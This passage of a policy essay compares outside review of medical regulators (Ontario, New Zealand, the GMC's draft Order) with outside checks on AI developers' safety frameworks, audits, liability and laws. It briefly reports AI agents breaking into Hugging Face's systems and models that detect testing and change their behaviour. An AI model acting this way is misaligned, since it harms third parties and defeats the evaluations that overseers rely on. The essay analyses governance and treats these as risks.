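| UK's PSA | The PSA itself | Ask the High Court to overturn a tribunal's decision | Can't appeal when the GMC closes a complaint before a hearing |

Ontario's board comes closest to the ideal of cheap outside appeal. A committee of the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario, the province's medical regulator, decides most complaints. If it does not send a case to a disciplinary hearing, either side has 30 days to ask the board for a review. There is no fee, the parties don't need lawyers, and the board's members come from outside the health professions. The college has to give the board its investigation file, which the board normally shares with both sides. This removes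 much of the cost of gathering evidence, which a fee waiver alone would not do.

The board asks whether the college's investigation was adequate and whether its decision was reasonable. It could send the complaint back if the committee had relied on the surgeon's notes without obtaining the electronic log. If the committee had obtained the log and an expert's opinion and then only cautioned him, the board might well let that decision stand, even if the board would have chosen a harsher one. The college has 150 days by law to deal with a complaint, and a complainant can go to the board if the college takes much longer.

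The Ontario board receives several hundred requests a year and confirms the college's decision in the great majority of them. That could mean the college decides carefully because it expects a review, or that the board defers to it too readily. We can't tell which from the reversal rate alone, because both would keep it low.

Ontario's health regulators were subject to cheap outside review, but in 2016 a task force appointed by the health minister strongly criticized how they handled sexual abuse of patients. In 2017 the legislature added to the list of acts for which a professional must lose their registration. Some of the regulators' leniency was in the penalties imposed after hearings, and the review board cannot change those.

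New Zealand goes further by having an outsider, the commissioner, decide first what should happen to a complaint. The country's accident compensation scheme pays for an injured patient's treatment and part of her lost earnings, and in return she can't sue for compensation. Since 2005 she hasn't had to show that anyone was at fault. Parliament created the commissioner in 1994, following Cartwright's recommendations. When a patient complains to the Medical Council, which regulates doctors, the council has to pass the complaint on to the commissioner, who still relies on doctors for clinical advice.

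Patients can complain and get an advocate's help for free. They don't have to prove an injury, because the commissioner asks whether someone breached their legal rights as patients, including the right to care that meets professional standards. The commissioner could therefore hold the forged notes against the surgeon even though they did not hurt anyone.

New Zealand also offers the best test of the fourth premise. *Relationship between complaints and quality of care in New Zealand* (Bismark and colleagues, 2006) compared complaints to the commissioner with a review of hospital records from 1998. Of 48 patients with serious, preventable injuries, two had complained. In the Harvard study of New York patients, who had to find a lawyer, the figure was eight out of 280. The numbers are too small for a close comparison, but making complaints free clearly did not lead most injured patients to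 complain. Patients were much more likely to complain about severe injuries. Elderly patients, Pacific patients and those from the poorest areas were much less likely to complain.

The commissioner now receives more than 3,000 complaints a year, formally investigates a small share and refers very few for possible prosecution. If the commissioner closes a patient's complaint, she can ask the Ombudsman to look at how the commissioner handled it, or seek judicial review, but she can't appeal on the merits. Some patients have asked Parliament to change this. New Zealand made a first outside decision easy to get, but patients have much the same problem when they want to challenge that decision.

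The PSA can itself appeal to the High Court if it thinks a tribunal's decision is not sufficient to protect the public. The patient doesn't need money or evidence, or even to know that the tribunal made a mistake. But the GMC's tribunals held only about one hearing for every 84 complaints in 2025, so this protection reaches very few complainants.

### The Bawa-Garba case

Doctors often cite the case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba as a reason to fear appeals against lenient decisions. In February 2011 Jack Adcock, a six-year-old boy with Down's syndrome and a heart condition, died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary. Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician who had recently returned from maternity leave, was looking after him and failed to recognise how ill he was. She was covering for absent colleagues, her consultant was away for much of the day, and a computer failure delayed Jack's blood results.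 In 2015 a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter.

In 2017 a tribunal suspended her for a year instead of striking her off, partly because of the hospital's failings. The GMC thought this was too lenient and appealed, and in January 2018 the High Court struck her off. Many doctors were furious, and supporters gave more than £300,000 towards her legal costs. That August the Court of Appeal restored the suspension, ruling that the tribunal was entitled to take the hospital's failings into account.

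This is a good objection to giving one side a much stronger right of appeal than the other. The GMC has an annual budget of £171.5 million, according to Mondaq, and more than £56 million of it goes to fitness to practise, while Bawa-Garba depended on donations. In the formula above, if a wronged doctor has a 5 percent chance of overturning a decision and the other side has a 50 percent chance, the board will discipline anyone it thinks is at least 9 percent likely to be guilty.

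This case is a weaker objection to cheap appeal for patients, because the regulator, not Jack's family, brought the appeal, and another outside court corrected the result. The main problem was that a trainee could not afford this correction by herself. Ontario's board avoids some of this problem by giving both sides the same free review.

After the High Court's ruling, the government asked Professor Sir Norman Williams to review gross negligence manslaughter in healthcare. In June 2018 he recommended that the GMC lose its right to appeal against tribunal decisions and that the PSA keep its own. He also wanted to stop the GMC demanding the notes in which doctors reflect on their mistakes. Many doctors believed that such notes were used against Bawa-Garba, and said they would no longer write theirs honestly.

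### The draft GMC Order

A previous government accepted Williams's recommendation on appeals but never carried it out, and the present one has proposed to keep the GMC's right to appeal. On 24 March 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care published a draft General Medical Council Order to replace most of the Medical Act 1983. The draft's proposals on appeals draw on Lord Mann's review of antisemitism and other racism in healthcare. According to the government's press release, *Mann recommendations agreed in consultation on GMC overhaul*, regulators had been too slow to act against doctors who used racist and antisemitic language. The GMC (2026) pointed out that the appeal proposals came from the government.

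The draft would also let the GMC's case examiners suspend a doctor or remove him from the register without a hearing, if he accepted the sanction or did not reply to their proposal. At present they can agree restrictions with a doctor but can't suspend or remove him. The table shows who could challenge each decision under the March draft.

| Decision | Doctor | Complainant | PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
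| GMC closes a complaint at the first assessment | Not applicable | Could ask the GMC to revise it only if GMC rules allowed | No listed power |
| Case examiner closes a case with no action | No appeal | Could ask the GMC to revise it only if GMC rules allowed | Could ask the GMC to revise it |
| Case examiner imposes a sanction | GMC appeal panel, with the GMC's permission, then the High Court | Could ask the GMC to revise it only if GMC rules allowed | Could ask the GMC to revise it |
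| Tribunal decides on interim restrictions | High Court | No appeal | High Court (new) |
| Tribunal makes its final decision | High Court | No appeal | High Court |

The GMC would also be able to appeal against both kinds of tribunal decision. The complainant would have no appeal to an outsider at any stage, so the draft would leave the old asymmetry in place for her.

The draft Order could also reduce outside review of serious cases. The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) points out that case examiners could now settle many cases that would previously have gone to a tribunal, whose decisions the PSA could appeal to a court. Under the draft, the PSA could only ask the GMC to reconsider. The GMC's own rules would set the grounds for such requests, which would leave the PSA's powers "effectively defined by the regulators we oversee". The PSA wants the Order itself to set the grounds, and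 wants the GMC to give reasons for refusing a request.

The PSA has a similar worry about the new appeal panel. The GMC would decide whether a doctor could appeal, and its own decision makers would hear the case. If they reduced his sanction too far, the PSA could not challenge the result. The PSA also warns of plea bargaining. If a doctor rejected a case examiner's first proposal, the examiner might offer him a milder one to avoid a hearing.

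The draft would increase outside review mainly for interim restrictions, which could last up to 18 months before the GMC had to ask a court for more time. GMC cases take almost two years on average, so a dangerous surgeon could keep operating for a long time if a tribunal wrongly refused to impose restrictions. The Professional Standards Authority can't currently appeal against such a decision, and it supports the new power to do so.

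The five-year rule generally stops the GMC from investigating allegations about events more than five years old unless an investigation is in the public interest. Ending the rule would also help complainants, particularly victims of sexual misconduct, who may need years before they can complain.

Under the draft, the Privy Council would no longer approve new GMC rules. The GMC would have to consult before making them, and the Privy Council could still step in if the GMC failed to do its job. The change matters to complainants because Rule 12 is part of a set of rules made by an Order of Council, whereas the GMC could decide alone whether the rule's successor lets them ask for a review. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP), which once jailed Thomas Bonham, opposes the change because it would weaken scrutiny of the GMC. The Confederation of British Surgery's *The GMC Reforms* (2026) also objects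 to concentrating so much power in one regulator, though it is mostly concerned with surgical training.

Medical bodies have fought hardest against the GMC's right of appeal. The British Medical Association (BMA), the main doctors' union, threatened legal action in June. BMA (2026) quoted Williams's view that ending this right would reduce doctors' mistrust of the GMC. The chief medical officer of the Medical and Dental Defence Union of Scotland told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that doctors had been promised this change since 2018. The RCP would leave these appeals to the PSA.

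Clinical Services Journal's *Coalition formed to oppose GMC’s right of appeal* reports that 88 percent of the PSA's appeals have succeeded since 2016, compared with 70 percent of the GMC's. The coalition argues that the GMC's right is therefore unnecessary, but these figures don't show that. The GMC has appealed in the cases of 60 doctors since 2016, so a 70 percent success rate would mean about 40 decisions changed. Whether the GMC's right is necessary depends mainly on how many of those decisions the PSA would have challenged if the GMC had not, which success rates don't measure.

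According to Pulse, the BMA also argued that the consultation process was unlawful because Lord Mann's full recommendations appeared only two weeks before the June deadline, and that ministers should at least consult again. Ministers did so on 3 December. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework* (2026) invites views on a revised draft, specifically on oversight of the GMC's fitness to practise decisions, until 11 February 2027. Ministers have reopened the question of who may challenge which decisions, so the March proposals in the table are not settled law. The PSA welcomed the new consultation.

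### Ostrom's cheap local courts

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom reached a related idea in *Governing the Commons* (1990), which compares communities that managed shared water, pasture, forests or fisheries successfully for a long time with others that failed. She identified eight "design principles" behind the successes. The sixth is that users and officials have rapid access to low-cost local arenas for settling conflicts with one another.

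One of her examples is the irrigation system around Valencia in Spain, where a water court has met for centuries outside the cathedral on Thursdays. A farmer who thinks a neighbour has taken water out of turn can state his case aloud, without a lawyer, and usually gets a decision on the spot. A ruling that took two years would be useless to him, because his crop would be dead by then.

Ostrom's cases support the view that low-cost dispute resolution helps self-government last, but not the claim that outside appeal keeps a regulator honest, because the judges in Valencia are farmers elected by the people who use the canals. A medical board made up of doctors would also meet Ostrom's standard for a low-cost local arena if patients could use it easily.

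The farmers also differ from patients in ways that make their system easier to keep honest. A farmer can see that his canal is dry, and he may be the accused next year, so he has reasons to want a court that is fair to both sides. Patients often can't tell that anything went wrong, and they don't elect the people who judge their doctors. Ostrom's successful communities also tended to follow several of her principles at once, such as monitoring users closely and starting with mild penalties, so we can't tell from her cases how much cheap dispute resolution achieved by itself.

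### The price of easy complaints

Making complaints easier can harm doctors, including those who did nothing wrong. *The impact of complaints procedures on the welfare, health and clinical practise of 7926 doctors in the UK* (Bourne et al., 2015) found that 17 percent of doctors with a recent or current complaint reported moderate to severe depression, compared with 9.5 percent of those who had never had one. Among doctors referred to the GMC, 26 percent did. Most doctors also said they practised more defensively, for example by ordering extra tests or avoiding difficult patients.

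Only about 8 percent of the doctors invited completed the survey, and distressed doctors may have been more likely to reply. Doctors who are already depressed may also make more mistakes and attract more complaints. But there is more serious evidence that investigations can be dangerous. Sarndrah Horsfall's 2014 review for the GMC found 28 suicides or suspected suicides among doctors in its fitness to practise procedures between 2005 and 2013.

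A right of appeal for complainants could make this worse, because a doctor whose case the GMC had closed would wait longer to know it was over. It could also add to a backlog that already harms both sides. The size of the increase would depend partly on how many complainants appealed. If 5 percent of those whose complaints the GMC closed at triage in 2025 had appealed, a review board would have had about 600 cases. If it had sent back a tenth of them, the GMC would have had about 60 more investigations on top of the 997 it opened. If half had appealed and the board had sent back the same share, the GMC would have had about 600 extra investigations. These rates are guesses, and a reformer would need to estimate the real ones before promising everyone a free appeal.

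Ontario's design limits the harm somewhat. The deadline is short, so the doctor learns fairly soon whether he faces a review. The board works mainly from the existing file instead of starting a new investigation. Faster decisions would help doctors as well as patients, since an innocent doctor has little to gain from a two-year process.

### Would money and staff do more?

A regulator might be lenient because it lacks the money to be strict. Law and Hansen found that boards with more staff disciplined more doctors, which is some of the best statistical evidence on medical discipline, and Georgia's board can't keep most of the fees it collects. There is no comparable evidence for cheap appeal. The case for it relies mainly on reasoning about incentives and on examples such as Ontario's, where nobody seems to have measured whether the review board made the college stricter.

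An appeal body would also achieve little without money for investigators. It could order Georgia's board to reopen a complaint, but if the board had no investigator available, the complaint would go back into the queue. Cheap appeal might even make matters worse by drawing staff away from more serious cases that nobody had appealed.

But money can't correct every kind of mistake. The tribunal in the Sathyanath case had a full hearing and an expert witness, and it still asked the wrong question. Georgia's board found doctors guilty of sexual misconduct and then let most of them go on practising. An extra investigator can find the electronic log, but if the board's members see it and decide that forgery deserves a private warning, somebody outside the board may still have to correct them.

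Researchers should be able to compare the two remedies directly. In 2009 British Columbia set up a health professions review board that, like Ontario's, lets complainants challenge a college's decision. A study could compare how often the province's colleges acted on complaints before and after 2009, using provinces without such a board as a control and adjusting for changes in each college's budget and staff.

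## The internal rules of AI developers and the outside checks on them

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly write their own safety rules, test their own models and judge the results themselves. A patient in Ontario can have an outsider review a closed complaint for free, but someone who thinks an AI company has released a dangerous model has no comparable right.

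Each company's main rulebook is its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities or risks require which safeguards. If tests suggest that a new model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the developer must, under a typical framework, add protections before release, such as filters that block dangerous answers. Named people decide whether the protections are good enough.

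An AI developer's safety framework binds only the company that wrote it, so it is closer to one surgeon's private rules about when to operate than to a medical board's rules, which bind every doctor in the state.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes its key commitment, that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the old policy as a set of capability levels, each paired with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable.

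Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. It lists the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do, and separately lists those Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic no longer promises to carry out the second list on its own.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the change. It had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but these tests don't prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models appear before such trials finish. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some safeguards needed at higher levels may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic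 cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

The main reason given in the policy itself is competition. If one developer paused while the others carried on, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the least careful companies would set the pace of development. Anthropic adds that this situation has not arisen yet.

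This is a serious argument against a promise to pause alone. If the GMC forbids an operation, a patient can't simply get it from a less careful British surgeon, whereas Anthropic's customers can go to another developer. But a company can make the same argument whenever a rival is careless, which is also when a pause would cost it the most. The argument about ambiguous thresholds is weaker, because uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is a good reason to let someone other than its developer decide.

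Anthropic partly agrees, writing that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety case is adequate. It still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a model that could double the pace of AI progress and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The other is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe and Anthropic has not. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments", which is a bit too strong given these promises, though Anthropic itself decides whether either situation has arisen.

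Anthropic can also change the policy again. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect, so outsiders may first learn of a change when it is already in force.

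Anthropic's (2026) version log lists three more versions by the end of May. Some changes tightened the policy. Since April, the trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and the reviewers need its approval. Another April change made it clearer that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but did not require it to do so.

Earlier changes sometimes loosened a rule that Anthropic was finding hard to meet. In 2024 it admitted completing one set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it began applying one of its security standards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that standard had to cover. Each change may have been sensible, but Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*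 that no outside body could object to the 2025 revision or demand a justification for it.

California has since made such changes a little harder. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own published rules. However, Anthropic meets these duties partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so California may be able to enforce that document but not the company's better-known policy.

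### Who inside a company can stop a release

At Anthropic, staff draft a risk report, other staff criticise it, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company can go ahead. The board and the trust normally receive the report after that decision. Anthropic needs their explicit approval only when it relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risk other companies' models already create.

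*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) described OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed evidence about dangerous capabilities and advised the company's leaders. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. They rotated every year, and nothing protected them from removal. The board relied on them for the information it needed to check the chief executive, which is much the same arrangement that Dame Janet Smith objected to at the GMC.

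Caputo borrows his remedy from independent government agencies. The board would have to approve appointments to the safety group, its members would be protected from dismissal, and a separate fund would pay for their work regardless of the company's growth. He accepts that this would slow decisions down. The remedy might also not be enough. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but within days he was reinstated and most of the board was leaving. The board had the legal power to remove him but lacked the support of the staff and investors the company depended on.

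OpenAI now has a stronger committee, which state officials helped to secure. Because OpenAI began as a charity, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed its plan to become a more ordinary business. In October 2025 they allowed the plan on conditions, one of which was that a safety committee of the charity that controls the business would keep the power to halt a release. This is the closest thing an American AI developer has to a charter in the medical sense, but it exists because of OpenAI's unusual history. A company that started as an ordinary business has no such obligation to the states.

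AI companies sometimes pause work voluntarily. In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. In September, after another incident, it announced a broader pause for its most capable models. Such pauses are expensive, so they are better evidence of good faith than a published promise. But the company itself decides when to stop and when it is safe to start again.

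### Users can refuse, but other people can't

A person who distrusts a chatbot can choose not to use it, and a business can buy a different one. This choice is a weak form of consent, because few customers can judge a model's risks and many employees have to use whatever their employer bought. Still, losing customers gives a developer a reason to be careful.

The worst risks from AI fall on people who are not customers. A patient who agrees to surgery accepts a danger mostly to herself. If someone uses a model to make a pathogen, the victims may never have heard of the company that built the model. Hugging Face did not agree to let OpenAI's agents attack its systems either.

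In medicine, patients decide whether a risk is worth taking, because doctors have no special expertise in what a patient values. Anthropic's risk reports have to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks to the world, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment. They know a great deal about the size of the risks, but they have no better claim than anyone else to decide which risks the rest of the world should accept, and their company earns money if they decide the risks are justified.

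Nobody could ask every affected person for consent, so only a government can plausibly give or refuse it for them. Rost rated six ways of governing AI against six standards from political theory. Companies' voluntary commitments failed four of the standards, including whether affected people can contest decisions. These are one person's ratings, and Rost acknowledges that the commitments may have done poorly because they are voluntary rather than because the models are powerful.

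### Suing a developer

Some people who believe that an AI product harmed them or their families have sued. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes a chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go forward, including those that treated the app as a defective product. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was to blame. After 16-year-old Adam Raine died, his parents sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in August 2025, and OpenAI denied responsibility.

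In one respect, AI developers are more exposed to liability than doctors. American courts usually defer to medical custom, but they don't give other industries this protection. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, although most tugs did not carry them. A court could similarly find that a practice shared by every leading AI developer was careless.

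But the claimant still has to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. Garcia had her son's conversations with the chatbot, but someone injured in a cyberattack may not know that the attacker used AI, let alone which model. Even if the victim finds out, the developer can argue that the attacker is to blame and could have carried out the attack with a rival's product.

European law makes some of this easier. An updated Product Liability Directive covers software in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the injury, not that the company was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. The directive covers harms such as injury and damaged property, but not purely financial losses. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal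 on AI liability in 2025.

The new American AI safety statutes, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, let each state's attorney general seek penalties, but neither gives injured people a right to damages.

Liability also gives a developer too little reason to prevent harm that would cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $500 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would cost half as much as the expected damage. Compensation also can't make up for deaths on a large scale.

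### Taking away permission

Doctors need a licence before they can treat anyone, but in most places AI developers need no permission to train or release a model, so the state has no licence to revoke.

The European Union comes closest to an exception. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it from the European market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover,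 whichever is higher.

Rost's ratings predate these powers. Rost rated the AI Act's accountability as "strained", partly because only three of the 27 member states had named both required national authorities by early 2025. This matters less for the most capable models, because the Commission supervises them directly.

Withdrawing a popular model would disrupt the many European businesses that had built products on it, so the threat has some of the same weakness as a threat to abolish the GMC. The threat of an order to fix one safeguard is more believable, and the threat of a large fine is even more believable.

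American states have much smaller penalties. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. When the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, New York will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, while $1 million is 0.005 percent of its revenue. Neither state law gives officials a general power to withdraw a dangerous model. The New York bill originally banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban.

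States may also have to defend these laws in court. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An order can't cancel a state law by itself, but Congress could, or a court could find that the law conflicts with federal law.

Federal officials have mostly asked AI developers to cooperate. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an order signed in June asks for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026). A month may be long enough to find an obvious danger, but officials would still need legal authority to stop the release.

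### Reporting a problem

Outsiders can only review problems they know about. Medical complaints usually come from patients, who have at least noticed that they are ill, but the first person to notice a problem with AI is often an employee of the company.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks if they report dangers to the authorities. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. Anthropic's policy goes further than the California law in some ways. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the policy, and can do so to more than one person. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

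That last promise matters because money can keep people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. In a survey, doctors who had kept quiet about incompetent colleagues often said they thought nothing would happen or feared retaliation. There is no comparable survey of AI researchers, but they have the same reasons to stay silent, and often a large financial stake as well.

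Companies must also report some problems themselves. In California they have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office. The office must review the companies' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

### The White House Accord

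On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the accord's four commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" will check them again. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

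The Accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump calls it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The government doesn't appoint the auditor, and there is no common way to test models (Kumari, *US AI accord*). The companies will meet to agree on standards.

Administration officials met with the companies on 3 December to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then. So a company can choose its auditor a month before it must set the standards for its controls.

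Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not specify who may audit or what independence means. An audit firm could help design a company's safety controls, agree to examine only some of them, and then publish a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules on who can do this work, but the case of Arthur Andersen, which did other work for Enron while auditing it, supports her point.

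Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial relationships, have someone else review the quality of their work, and list in their reports what they did not examine. These changes would help, but the company would still choose and pay the auditor. The Accord has no equivalent of the public board that Congress set up after Enron to inspect auditors. The federal task force set up to put the Accord into practice will consult consumers and public interest groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It may also let the industry form its own regulatory body, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

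The table compares the Accord with the main laws.

| Instrument | Who can start a review | Who pays | Who sees the result | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company | The company | Its board committee, with no duty to publish | The committee tells the company to fix the problem |
| California's SB 53 | The state, after a report from the company or the public | Mainly the state | State officials, with an anonymised public summary each year | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
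| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A state office, which companies must tell about incidents within 72 hours | Large developers, through fees | The office, which publishes an annual report | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, including after an alert from its scientific panel | Mainly the Commission | The Commission, subject to confidentiality rules | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal of the model |

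New York's arrangement has an advantage over California's because its office gets money from fees on the companies it watches. Georgia's medical board shows why this matters, but the state kept most of the fees that doctors paid there, so those fees did very little to help patients.

### Annual audits and evaluators who stay

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of AI developers. These audits don't depend on a victim who knows what happened, can afford to act and isn't afraid to, so they avoid much of what stops injured patients from appealing. A fixed schedule also makes it harder for a company to avoid scrutiny at a bad moment. But a yearly audit is slow for this industry, since a developer may release several models between audits. And if the company chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do in financial auditing, the auditor has the same reason to be lenient as under the Accord.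 The requirement would be much stronger if an official could reject a weak auditor or review a sample of the audits.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" and committed Anthropic to it whatever other companies did. Altman then promised that OpenAI would match it.

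An embedded evaluator can see a problem while the company is still deciding what to do about it, whereas an auditor who comes once a year sees what the company kept. But an evaluator who works among the staff every day may come to see things as they do, much as doctors on a medical board sympathise with the doctor in front of them. An important safeguard is the right to publish bad findings without the company's permission, which gives the company a strong reason to fix problems first. Evaluators who can only tell the chief executive are closer to consultants. Under a voluntary pledge, the company can end the review it started, so nobody outside can make it keep an evaluator it finds inconvenient.

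Anthropic's existing rules for reviewers of its risk reports are fairly good on this point. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and shouldn't depend entirely on companies like it for their income. They see an almost complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Apart from confidential information, they can publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

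However, Anthropic requires this review only when a report covers a model that could double the pace of AI progress and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. When Anthropic announced the policy in February, none of its models met that test, though it was already trying out reviews voluntarily. The reviewers' comments are not binding, and Anthropic may receive them after it has made its decision. A separate yearly review by an outsider checks only whether the company followed its own procedures, so it would catch a missing report but not a bad judgment.

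Government evaluators can be just as dependent on the companies. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release, but Rost notes that companies can refuse it access, that nobody has to tell Parliament when they do, and that the institute can't block a release. The Professional Standards Authority has more power over the GMC than the institute has over AI companies, because it can challenge a lenient tribunal decision in court.

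### The developers' case for self-regulation

The companies have a good case for doing much of this work themselves. Their staff know how the models behave, which tests a model can pass without being dangerous, and which safeguards users have learned to get around. Few government bodies could hire enough people with this knowledge, and anyone they hired would need access to the companies' models.

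Companies can also act faster than legislatures. Anthropic had a framework in 2023, and it says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect a year and a half later. Anthropic's rules helped shape the later laws in California, New York and Europe. In medicine, the GMC similarly told doctors in 1998 to explain risks in broadly the way the UK Supreme Court first required in 2015.

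Anthropic says its old policy improved its own safeguards too. To meet the policy's rules on biological and chemical weapons, the company built better filters for dangerous requests and answers. A company might build such filters anyway to protect its reputation, but a public commitment gives safety staff a rule to cite when colleagues want to launch early.

These arguments are strongest for technical questions, such as how to test whether a filter works. They are much weaker support for letting a company judge whether it kept its own promises, since an outsider can often check that from dates and documents. They don't show that a company should decide how much risk the public must accept. The companies don't quite claim that authority, at least in public. When OpenAI welcomed Trump's June order, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that safety frameworks should develop "through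 democratic institutions". But Caputo notes that companies also used the case for self-regulation to oppose SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

### Where medicine is a poor guide

Medical regulators have enough doctors to compare that they can tell whether one doctor's repeated malpractice claims are just bad luck. But only six companies signed the Accord, and the disasters that people fear most have not happened, so a regulator can't wait for a pattern of harm to show which companies are careless. It has to judge a company by its precautions and near misses, which are much harder to measure than injuries.

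The developer also holds most of the evidence. The patient whose surgeon rewrote his notes has her own memory of those three days, a body that another doctor can examine, and perhaps an electronic log that the hospital controls. An outsider studying an unreleased model has only what the developer provides. Even full access may not be enough. Rost cites research in which advanced models could tell with up to 80 percent accuracy that they were being tested, and says that such models adjust their behaviour. Tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous but can't prove that it isn't. More investigation may therefore not give the clear answer that the DeMarzo model assumes.

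Because there are so few companies, an outside check on AI developers need not depend on complaints from victims nearly as much as medicine's does. The GMC can't put an inspector beside each of about 400,000 doctors, so it has to rely heavily on complaints. A government could afford to keep a team of evaluators permanently inside each of six AI companies, and the cost would be tiny compared with what the companies spend on computing.

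But having so few companies also makes the strongest penalty harder to use. When a tribunal strikes off a surgeon, his patients can usually find another one. If a government shut down one of the leading developers, millions of people and businesses would lose a service they rely on, and the remaining developers would gain even more power. Officials would hesitate to do it, and the company would know that.

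## Proposals to license AI engineers or charter a self-regulatory body

Officials who would hesitate to shut down a leading AI developer might still take away one engineer's licence, suspend one model or strike an auditor off a register. Several proposals would create these smaller penalties. One would license the engineers who build AI, as states license doctors. Another would make developers join a body like the one that polices American brokers. A third would have state-approved private companies check AI systems, and California has passed a mild version. Some health researchers also want medical AI systems to be licensed.

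To compare them, suppose an attacker uses an AI model to break into a small clinic's computers and wipe its patient records. The clinic never bought anything from the model's developer. Its manager suspects that the developer skipped a safety test that would have exposed the danger, and she wants someone to investigate.

### Licensing the engineers

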